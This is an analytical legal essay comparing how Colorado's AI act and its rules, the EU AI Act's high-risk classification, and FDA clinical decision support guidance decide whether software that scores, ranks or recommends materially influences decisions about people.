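The second condition mixes two ideas, and the act doesn't settle which reading is right. "Affects the outcome" suggests that the decision would have been different without the software, but the examples describe what the software does, and software can score an applicant without changing the decision. Suppose a loan applicant scores 38 and has no income. The employee would have refused the loan anyway, so the score did not affect the outcome in the first sense, even though the software scored the applicant.

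### Exclusions that depend on influence, and some that do not

Several exclusions limit the act to outputs that matter:

- incidental, trivial or clerical uses of an output;
- routine decisions and processes, such as scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage, unless they materially influence someone's access to a job, loan or other listed opportunity;
- narrow procedural tasks that neither generate a prediction or inference about a person nor materially influence a decision;
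- tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

The second and third exclusions add little because they repeat the influence test. They exclude only systems that do not materially influence a decision, which the act would not cover anyway. The last exclusion is more significant because it has no such condition.

A summary can change a decision without containing a score. If software condenses a ten-page application and leaves out the applicant's promotion, the recruiter may never learn of it. The attorney general's August 2026 draft defined an "inference" as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" that the system reaches. Under that definition, a summary that calls a candidate unfocused would contain an inference, but one that only omits the promotion would not, even though the omission might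 do more damage.

Other exclusions apply however strongly a system influences a decision. One covers activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a lender that refuses a loan because its software suspects fraud may have no duties to the applicant under the act. By contrast, the European cases on Article 22 centred on the Uber drivers who lost their accounts over suspected fraud. The act's main duties also do not apply to organisations that federal health privacy law covers, except when they make employment decisions. These include health insurers, so a system like the one Cigna allegedly used to reject claims in bulk would largely fall outside the act.

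### What an applicant receives

Before a covered system influences a decision, the deployer must tell people that it uses the system. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough, so the deployer doesn't have to contact each person.

The more useful duties begin after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse terms. The deployer then has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data behind the result. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data, and can ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

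The right to correct data does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct an income that the lender recorded as $20,000 instead of $50,000, but cannot demand a score of 60 because 38 is unfair. Human review is the better remedy for that complaint, because the reviewer must understand the main factors behind the output and cannot default to it.

The attorney general's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have required fairly specific explanations. A business could not simply cite its "internal standards", though it could cite a credit score and length of employment. If a risk score was a principal reason, the business would have to disclose it. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a system predicted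 a high likelihood of property damage. The landlord would have to disclose the score, 82 out of 100, and explain that it came from rental history and credit data.

In another example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that the automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The candidate therefore learns more than OQ did from either the credit agency or the lender, and has something definite to challenge. But this is the employer's own account of the weighting, which may differ from how its interviewers behaved.

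Developers must give deployers instructions, known limitations and a description of the training data. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft extended obligations to "midstream" developers, which build another company's covered system into their own product. Without that extension, a lender that buys software from one company might get no information about another company's scoring model inside it.

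### Two draft standards and a shared presumption

The act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August 2026 the office published two competing standards for public comment in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

Both drafts contained the same presumption. A business using a rank, score, recommendation or similar output would have to show that the output did not materially influence the decision if:

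1. the output was about the person concerned;
2. the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or the business used it to screen what the decision-maker saw; and
3. the outcome was consistent with it.

This places the burden on the party with the records. In Germany, by contrast, the Munich court requires a consumer to prove how a company used a score that the consumer may never have seen.

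The standards differed over what "de minimis" means, and therefore over what a business had to prove.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors are de minimis | Those with only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact | Those that are not a substantial factor |
| What happens if other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may be de minimis if the others played a significantly larger role |
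| Evidence against influence | An independent judgment recorded before the output was available; a decision-maker who never viewed it; an inconsistent decision; a documented cut-off on some other factor; other proof of independent judgment | An independent review of substantial other information; an outcome consistent with that information; authority to decide; enough subject knowledge |

Standard 1 lists its evidence as alternatives, while Standard 2 joins its four items with "and", which suggests that a business needs all of them. Standard 2 would still usually be easier to satisfy, because a careful recruiter produces all four kinds of evidence in ordinary work but will rarely have proof that seeing a score made no difference. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, expected Standard 1 to cover even a recommendation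 that only slightly influences a decision.

Standard 1 is the more natural reading of the act. Few people would call a factor trivial just because it was less than substantial, and Standard 2 comes close to restoring the phrase that the legislature removed. Standard 2 also resembles California's test, since both depend partly on whether a reviewer with knowledge and authority studied other information.

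The choice of standard matters for the points system in the credit scoring cases. An agency's score supplied only 20 of the 100 available points, but the lender refused the loan because the applicant's score was poor. Under Standard 1, the lender would struggle to call that impact trivial. Under Standard 2, it could argue that income and debts played a significantly larger role, as they did in the formula, even though an average score would have changed the outcome.

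### A recruiter reads a ranking, then interviews

Suppose 60 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the ranking, interviews the top ten and hires the candidate ranked third. The recruiter rejects the candidate ranked ninth, who interviewed badly.

The presumption applies to the ninth candidate under both drafts, because the recruiter saw the low rank before forming a view and the rejection is consistent with that rank. Under Standard 1, the employer probably cannot rebut the presumption because of that early look at the ranking, and showing that the interview carried more weight would not help. Under Standard 2, the employer could probably rebut it by producing the interview notes and showing that the recruiter had the necessary knowledge and authority.

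The candidate in thirtieth place never got an interview. If the recruiter did not open that application, the ranking was decisive and could not plausibly fall outside either standard. The same ranking can therefore materially influence one applicant's rejection and be a de minimis factor in another's.

| What happened to the applicant | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank, no interview, and nobody read the file | Covered | Covered |
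| Ninth place, then a poor interview with a recruiter who had seen the ranking | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| The interviewer recorded a rejection before seeing the ranking, and kept to it | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| The interviewer recorded "hire", saw the low rank and changed it to a rejection | Should be covered, but the employer has a listed kind of evidence on its side | May escape if the interview notes could also support a rejection |
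| First place, but the recruiter preferred someone else | No presumption, so the state must prove influence | The same |

The fourth row is the clearest example of influence in the table, and both standards fit it poorly. Under Standard 1, a judgment recorded in advance counts as evidence against influence, but the final decision is not expressly required to match it. A sensible regulator would compare the two, as researchers do when they measure influence this way. Standard 2 has a deeper problem because most interviews contain something good and something bad, so an employer can often find information consistent with whichever decision it made.

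### The Chamber's objection and EPIC's

The office chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October. Rule 2.2 of the draft defined a de minimis factor using the "significantly larger role" test. Rule 6.1 kept the presumption and let a business rebut it with an independent review, a consistently applied cut-off or other evidence from the time of the decision. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice of Standard 2 on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

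Crenshaw mainly objected that the presumption still depended on a match between output and outcome, which "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software triggers the presumption, and this will happen more often as the software becomes more accurate.

The statistical point is right. In both of the lending offices compared earlier, most decisions that matched the software would have matched it anyway.

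It is a weaker argument against the presumption, though. A presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and an applicant who did not see the recruiter at work cannot produce any. If the presumption is wrong, the business only has to provide an explanation and perhaps a second review, because a finding of material influence does not establish discrimination.

The Chamber's alternative would also miss too many influential systems. Crenshaw wanted the test to rest on the reviewer's authority, knowledge, independent review and retained power to change the result. But in the résumé experiment, biased recommendations influenced reviewers who had complete freedom to choose. He also asked the office to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because they exercise no discretion. That makes sense for a minimum-age check, but the exemption would also cover a rule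 that refuses everyone with a score under 40, where the score alone determines the refusal.

The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but objected that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Their concern fits Standard 2 well, because its list of evidence mostly describes a properly conducted review, and such a review can still end in a decision that would have been different without the score.

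An output can also change a decision that does not match it, a weakness in the match condition that neither side's main point addresses. Suppose an employee would have lent an applicant $10,000, the software recommends $2,000, and the employee settles on $6,000. The decision does not match the recommendation, but the recommendation still reduced the loan by $4,000. Compromises like this may be common. In the South Korean pension experiment, people who moved toward the AI's advice moved about halfway on average. An employee who distrusts the software might even be influenced to do the opposite of what it recommends.

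### The rules adopted in November

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that they were not yet final in early December. Standard 2 largely prevailed, since the evidence accepted against influence under the rules follows it. That evidence includes an independent review of substantial information other than the system's output.

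The presumption, as Staney quotes it, applies when the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. A business can now cite a mismatch between the output and the decision as evidence in its defence. If a match is no longer a condition of the presumption, the rules address Crenshaw's objection by extending the presumption to more decisions, which the Chamber probably does not want. The presumption would then cover the $6,000 loan. But the lender could cite the gap between $6,000 and $2,000 as evidence that the recommendation did not matter, so the rules may correct the mistake in the presumption but repeat it in the defence.

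The adopted text also contains a hiring example similar to the one above, in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews the candidates and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires whoever the software ranked first and considers no other evidence, the employer can't rebut it.

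The standard is more demanding than the August version because it also requires the decision-maker to have had "the time reasonably necessary" for the review. The California employer whose recruiters spend two minutes on each application could have trouble meeting this requirement, even if those recruiters have full authority. An investigator can also check the time available, because two recruiters handling 10,000 applications have a limited number of minutes for each.

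The rules are stricter for the review that a rejected person requests than for the first decision. A recruiter can read the score before making the first decision, and the employer may still avoid the act by showing that the recruiter did other work too. If the employer cannot show this, the rejected person can request a second review, in which AI "may not assist". The deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The second review is probably better, but only people whose first review was inadequate or undocumented have a right to it.

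The final rules also cover more kinds of decision than the August draft, which defined financial services as things like loans, payments and bank accounts. The adopted version expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Software that recommends which struggling borrowers should get a payment plan may now be covered, even if the lender approved their loans years earlier.

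### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

As in New York City, a business first decides for itself whether the law covers it. The act requires deployers to keep compliance records for three years, but it defines a deployer as someone who uses a covered system. A business that decides its software has too little influence to be covered will therefore conclude that it has no duty to keep records. The presumption partly fills this gap. If the attorney general investigates, the business will need records of what its reviewers read and how long they had, so it has a reason to keep them even if it believes the act does not apply.

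That incentive depends on the chance of an investigation. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals get no new right to sue. Until 2030, a business generally gets 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That may be enough to write to a few companies, but it would not pay for many inquiries into how recruiters use rankings.

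Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised concerns at the 26 October hearing about the tight deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws. The attorney general's office had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind the office and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

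A court may give them some of that time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act, and the case continued after the legislature replaced it. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended as a result. Staney says the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Unless the judge rules soon, businesses will have to comply from 1 January while the only official who can enforce the act is still waiting for the court.

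## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and the exception for limited tasks

Under the EU AI Act, the provider classifies a system before anyone uses it, whereas in Colorado an investigator has to find out what a recruiter read and for how long. When a lender buys a credit scoring system, the system's legal class is therefore already settled, and the lender's employees cannot lower it by treating the score with caution.

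Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Their providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and accuracy, and their deployers must arrange human oversight. Article 6 sets out which systems are high-risk. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, the Commission had to publish guidelines on the article by 2 February 2026. It published only a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May.

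The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*).

### Five questions in order

A provider works through Article 6 in five steps:

1. Is the product an AI system at all?
2. Is it a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one? If the product also needs an assessment by an outside body, the system is high-risk.
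3. If not, does its intended purpose appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses?
4. If it does, is the system's task limited enough for the exception in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter?
5. Does the system profile people? If so, the filter is unavailable and the system stays high-risk.

Some powerful software falls outside the Act because it is not an AI system. An AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and the European Commission notes that some automated decision-making systems do not meet this definition. If a lender's staff wrote their own formula that assigns points for income, debts and a credit agency's score, the formula probably does not infer anything in this sense. The Act would then not cover it, even if the lender used it to refuse applicants without human involvement, although Article 22 of the GDPR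 could.

The second question mostly concerns physical safety, and the filter does not apply to systems it covers. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software for robot-assisted surgery as an example. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

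Most decisions about individuals come under the third question. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Within each area it lists particular uses, and a use missing from the list is not high-risk, even if it closely resembles a listed use. For example, the European Commission places an airport gate outside the list if it only compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip, but on the list if it also compares the face with a criminal database.

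### A human reviewer does not lower the class

Under Article 22 and California's regulations, a company can avoid duties by having a competent person make the decision. The European Commission rejects this route for the AI Act. A person's involvement does not change what a system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight to avoid the high-risk classification. Involvement can still be evidence that the system's task is limited, for instance when a person always finishes the assessment before the software starts.

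This position deals well with reviewers who defer to the software. Both lenders compared under Article 22, the one that refused people automatically and the one whose employees read every file, would be using a high-risk system. So would a lender whose employees glance at the score and almost always ignore it. The provider's costs would be the same in all three cases.

### Software sold for almost any purpose

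It is hard to say what a general-purpose chatbot is for. Customers may use it to write birthday messages or to choose between job applicants, and its provider may have described neither use.

The European Commission treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the sales material, terms and technical documents present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. If a company's terms forbid using its chatbot for hiring, but its website shows a manager pasting in ten CVs and asking for the best three, the company would probably be the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

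The rule stops providers from advertising a use and disclaiming it in the small print. It also lets them avoid high-risk duties easily, by clearly excluding every Annex III use in all their documents. Even if managers still pasted in CVs, the provider would have no high-risk duties as long as it neither intended nor encouraged this.

### The four limited tasks

The filter is meant to exempt software that serves a listed purpose but does only minor work. The idea comes from Recital 53, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, which describes a system without material influence as one that has no "impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making" (reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 53*). Colorado disregards trivial factors, but this wording makes no exception for small effects. Read literally, it would count the lending office's score as a material influence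 even though the score changed only 1% of decisions.

Article 6(3) lists four kinds of task that typically do not materially influence a decision. A system that meets one of these conditions normally qualifies for the exception, and providers do not have to measure its effect on decisions. The European Commission gives examples of tasks that meet each condition and tasks that do not.

| Condition | Software that can pass | Software that fails |
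|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one |
| Detecting decision patterns | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Derives criteria from earlier decisions and proposes a new assessment |
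| Preparatory task | Shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends how to decide the claim |

A narrow procedural task can take place during an assessment if it only organises or reformats data. The Commission would also apply the exception to software that spots incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants. Wrongly returning a complete form may harm the applicant by causing them to miss a deadline, but the error is easy to classify as procedural because nobody has yet considered the substance of the application.

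The second condition depends on the word "improve", which the Commission contrasts with "review". A person must have completed the work and reached a result, which the software may only verify or refine. The improvement should not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. That limit is hard to reconcile with the example of software that flags contradictions. If an official rereads a flagged refusal, finds a mistake and grants the benefit, the software has helped to change the claimant's position, and the agency may well have bought it for that purpose.

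Software that detects patterns can have a larger role in a decision, because its findings may lead a person to replace the original assessment. But the Commission requires a proper human review, which must consider the evidence behind the first assessment as well as the software's comparison. This is the only one of the four conditions that expressly depends on the quality of a later review. The comparison can also mislead. For example, if an office has wrongly refused a group of claimants for years, the software will flag an official who starts approving them.

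A preparatory task comes before the assessment. General information can qualify, but a specific recommendation on a case cannot, because the European Commission considers that it plays "a decisive role" in the decision. This overstates how much recommendations influence people, since most of the judge's decisions in Dane County would have matched the recommendation even without it. The rule is still sensible for a test that providers apply before sale, when nobody knows how much weight users will give a recommendation.

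The preparatory condition is weaker because it may exempt tools that can substantially affect a decision. Recital 53 lists searching, indexing and linking documents as preparatory tasks. But a search tool that misses the only favourable medical report in a file may harm a benefits claimant more than a recommendation that the official disregards. A regulator could object that the recital also requires a preparatory output to have a very low possible impact on the assessment. But the provider would have to judge that impact without seeing the files on which the tool will fail.

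### No separate assessment of risk

According to the European Commission, the filter's four conditions are exhaustive, so software that meets none of them is not exempt even if it is harmless. The Commission also says there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk, so a system that meets one condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

Recital 53 could be read differently. It mentions listed systems that do not materially influence decisions "or do not harm those interests substantially", which suggests that limited harm might be enough for an exemption. For example, software that checks a bus ticket and recommends whether a benefits office should repay a claimant's €5 fare influences the outcome but can hardly do serious harm. If this is a listed use, the provider could rely on the recital's second alternative, but under the draft the recommendation alone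 would keep the software in the high-risk class.

The Commission's list of tasks is practical because companies have an interest in finding their own products' risks small, and a list gives them less to argue about. Applying it still requires judgment, because the Commission also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. It is unclear what happens to software that meets a condition on paper but sways many decisions in practice. The Commission closes one loophole by assessing modules together where their joint output influences a decision.

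### Profiling cancels the exception

A listed system that profiles people can never use the exception for limited tasks. The European Commission applies the GDPR's definition of profiling, which requires automated processing. An AI system's processing is always automated, so the provider only has to check whether the system uses personal data and is meant to evaluate something about a person.

Evaluation means prediction, assessment or judgement. Merely sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. Customs software that uses a shipment's route, contents and container number to assess its risk does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

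A system can profile someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions. That could qualify as detecting decision patterns, but the system also evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews. It therefore profiles the recruiters, so the exception does not apply.

This rule matters more than the four conditions in familiar cases such as credit scoring and CV ranking. A credit score predicts how reliably someone will repay, and a CV ranking estimates how well someone will do a job. Both are profiling and both are on the list, so the system that gave the loan applicant a score of 38 is high-risk whatever the lender does with the score. The filter is mainly useful for tools that handle documents, check finished work or look up rules.

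### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market or into service. If the provider relies on the exception, the European Commission expects a written assessment with four parts: the intended purpose, why that purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must give the assessment to a national market surveillance authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database, and the Commission encourages deployers to check the claim there before they buy.

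After that, neither the provider nor the deployer has the Act's high-risk duties for that system. An authority can re-examine the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The 2026 amendment kept registration but removed two items that the Act's 2024 text had required, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available. The European Parliament and Council said the change was meant to reduce costs, but called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The public will now be able to see which condition a provider claims, but not why. *Article 49* also places some registrations, including those for policing and migration, in restricted sections that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

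This is still an improvement on New York City, where an employer can decide that a hiring tool is not covered and tell nobody. Someone who finds a tool listed as exempt in the EU database at least knows that a company has claimed the exemption and written down its reasons. But only providers that admit their system is on the Annex III list have to register. If a provider decides at the third step that its product serves some other purpose, it does not register the product, and outsiders will find no entry for it.

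### New dates and guidelines still in draft

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The Act originally applied them to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as the main reasons. They also cited stakeholders' requests for clearer rules and help with compliance. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

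If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a lender could buy a scoring system in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and neither company would have to meet the high-risk rules. This gives providers a reason to launch before the date and delay significant design changes. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

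The guidelines are also unfinished. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. In September, the Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred readers to the draft.

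Critics of the Act want opposite revisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave more time. Palmiotto worries that the Act protects people too little when a system plays a small part. On classification, Raposo's description of the changes is largely accurate. The amendment left the Annex III list and the four filter conditions unchanged, so it did not address either critic's concern.

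### What a list fixed in advance cannot see

A list of purposes is predictable because a provider can check Annex III before it writes any code, and the list is the same in all member states. Providers cannot get the same predictability from Colorado's test, which depends on how much each customer relies on the output. One employer may give a tool's output little weight while another lets it determine decisions.

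Because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, the classification doesn't account for unexpected uses. Suppose a provider sells software that puts job applications into a standard format, and the software is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. An employer notices that it records how many fields each applicant left blank, and starts rejecting everyone with more than three. The software now determines who gets an interview, although the provider's documents haven't changed.

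The European Commission says that, under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer would then have to document the system, assess its conformity and meet the other requirements itself. This puts responsibility on the party that created the risk, but it is a heavy burden for a small employer that has only found a new use for a column in a table. It is also unclear whether using a tool differently always counts as modifying its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

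Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25 has required the original provider to give the new provider technical documents, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers that exclude hiring and credit to stay out of the high-risk class will often have made such a statement. An employer that ranks CVs with a chatbot despite the exclusion could therefore become the provider of a recruitment system without any right to learn how it works.

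Some harmful uses are on no list. The entry on insurance covers life and health policies, so software that prices car insurance falls outside it. The entry on credit scoring excludes the detection of financial fraud, much as Colorado's act does. The European Commission also reads that entry as excluding systems that assess a business owner's creditworthiness for a loan to her company. It reasons that the company is the main beneficiary, but the owner may lose her savings if the company cannot repay.

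The EU AI Act differs most from Colorado's law on housing. Annex III has no entry for private landlords who screen tenants. Software that sets deposits by predicting property damage, as in the Colorado attorney general's example, would be high-risk in the EU only if it also served a listed purpose, such as evaluating the tenant's creditworthiness.

Legislators expected gaps like this and gave the Commission ways to fill them. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new law, if they fall within one of the eight existing areas and are about as risky as those already listed. Tenant screening could plausibly join the entries on essential private services. The Commission can also remove uses or change the filter conditions. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to any of these changes, and either can extend that period by another three months.

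That is quick by the standards of EU legislation, but the process begins only once the Commission knows about the problem. Providers of unlisted systems do not register in the database, so the Commission would have to learn about tenant screening from complaints, researchers or the press, and a tenant who does not know that software set the deposit is unlikely to complain.

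## FDA guidance: can the clinician check the recommendation

US medical device law, like the EU AI Act, classifies software largely by what its developer intends it to do. For software that advises doctors, the classification also depends on whether the doctor can check the advice. If the doctor can, and three other conditions hold, the software is not a medical device, and the developer can sell it without a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

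### Four conditions that must all hold

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the agency explains its reading in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it tells developers what the agency plans to enforce. Software qualifies only if its developer intends all of the following:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
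2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Software that fails any one of the conditions is a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The patient's protection comes from these checks on the product. Whether or not the software is a device, the patient doesn't get the notice or appeal that Colorado's act might provide.

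The first condition depends on the type of input, not on how much the software influences anyone. Software that analyses five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor is a device, even if it only points out a possible irregularity and suggests a follow-up test. But software that takes a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and ranks the possible treatments can fall outside the definition of a device, even though it probably has more effect on what happens to the patient.

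The type of input is only a rough guide to whether a person can check the result. The rule makes some sense, because a doctor can look up a potassium level but cannot easily repeat a calculation on thousands of pixels. But a radiologist can look at the same image and disagree with the software. The rule is also hard to apply to repeated measurements. One blood glucose test is medical information and readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, but the FDA does not say how many readings make a pattern.

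The fourth condition is closer to the influence tests in other laws. Under Article 22, a regulator looks at whether a reviewer actually influenced a decision, whereas the FDA looks at whether the software and its labelling would allow a proper review. A product can therefore meet the condition even if its users never open the explanation.

### The 2022 guidance and the revision of January 2026

In 2022 the FDA read the third condition strictly. According to Innolitics' transcript *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, software failed the condition if it gave one specific output instead of a list of options, supported a time-critical decision, or produced a risk score for a disease. The FDA's reason was automation bias. It thought clinicians were more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, and that urgent decisions left them too little time to consider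 it. Under this reading, a medical version of the lender's 0-to-100 score would have been a device no matter how cautiously doctors used it.

Lawyers for the industry objected that Congress had set no such limits. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quotes one complaint that the FDA was "adding words not found in the statute". Jeffrey Senger, a former acting chief counsel at the agency, argued that all decision support is automation, so concern about automation bias would count against all of it. His argument goes too far, because some designs may encourage uncritical acceptance more than others. The FDA rejected a formal petition about the guidance in January 2025, then loosened some of the same positions a year later, as the National Law Review points out.

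The FDA published the looser version on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare it with the 2022 text and find the largest changes in the third condition.

| | 2022 guidance | Guidance of 6 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold |
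| A risk score | Fails the third condition | The FDA deleted this statement and lists some scores among the products it will leave alone |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Mainly a matter for the fourth condition, along with the level of automation |
| What developers should disclose | Inputs, the algorithm's logic or methods, datasets and validation | Similar topics, but a summary of the "general approach" may be enough, with the most useful information first |

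The change on single recommendations removed an incentive for developers to add inferior options. Under the 2022 guidance, if clinical guidelines supported only one antibiotic for a patient, a developer had reason to list inferior drugs alongside it, even though they would not help a doctor check the first choice.

But the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Software that wrongly overlooks a second treatment will present the first as the only one, so the same error could harm the patient and make the product appear to qualify for leniency. The law firm Covington also notes that the FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute, so a product with a single output is still legally a device, and the agency can start enforcing the rules again.

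The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with one substantive edit. Its revision history lists a "minor correction" on pages 13 and 14 that removed reference to time-critical decision-making to match the earlier update. Gonzalez and Newberger had noticed that one such reference remained in the discussion of the third condition. In the 2022 text, lists of options met that condition only if the software did not support time-critical decisions, and a cross-reference under the fourth condition repeated the limit. The corresponding passages in the reissued guidance omit the limit.

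Urgent software is still regulated after the correction because it fails the fourth condition. Urgency also remains partly relevant to the third. The FDA still gives the example of an alarm for sepsis or stroke, which it says fails "Criterion 3 or 4" partly because it supports a time-critical decision.

### Two ranked lists and two heart predictions

Two programs, one for cancer drugs and one for depression treatments, illustrate the fourth condition most clearly. Both match a patient's diagnosis and demographics to a database of clinical studies and produce a ranked list of approved treatments, but only the depression program is a device.

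The two programs differ in what they show the doctor. The cancer program, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and shows which studies best match the patient. It also explains the ranking and displays the drugs' warnings. The depression program does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches. If its developer added this material, the program could fall outside the device category even though its ranking would be the same and no more accurate.

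The FDA assumes that the doctor has enough time and training to assess the studies. If a ranking relies on ten studies and each takes 20 minutes to read, checking it for one patient would take more than three hours. A doctor with a full waiting room will probably read at most the summary, but the program still passes because the material is available.

A third program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reports its overall performance, it is still a device because the doctor gets no clear account of which information it took from the patient's record, how the training cases varied by factors such as breast density and ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

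Software that supports urgent decisions remains under FDA oversight no matter how much it discloses. The FDA does not intend to oversee software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it remains a device that the agency intends to oversee. This makes sense for a patient who may need treatment immediately, although a doctor could read a page of explanation well within 24 hours. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", so a developer whose software predicts risk over the next week has little guidance on whether the term applies.

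### Why software for patients is different

The exemption covers advice to health care professionals, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Software that gives similar recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, however well it explains them. One of the FDA's examples is software that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes. It fails the third condition because its user is not a professional, and the fourth because the decision is time-critical.

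A patient usually lacks the training to judge whether a study applies to them, and may act on the advice before anyone else has looked at it. A rule based on professional status is easy to apply but imperfect, since someone who has managed diabetes for thirty years may understand insulin better than a newly qualified nurse.

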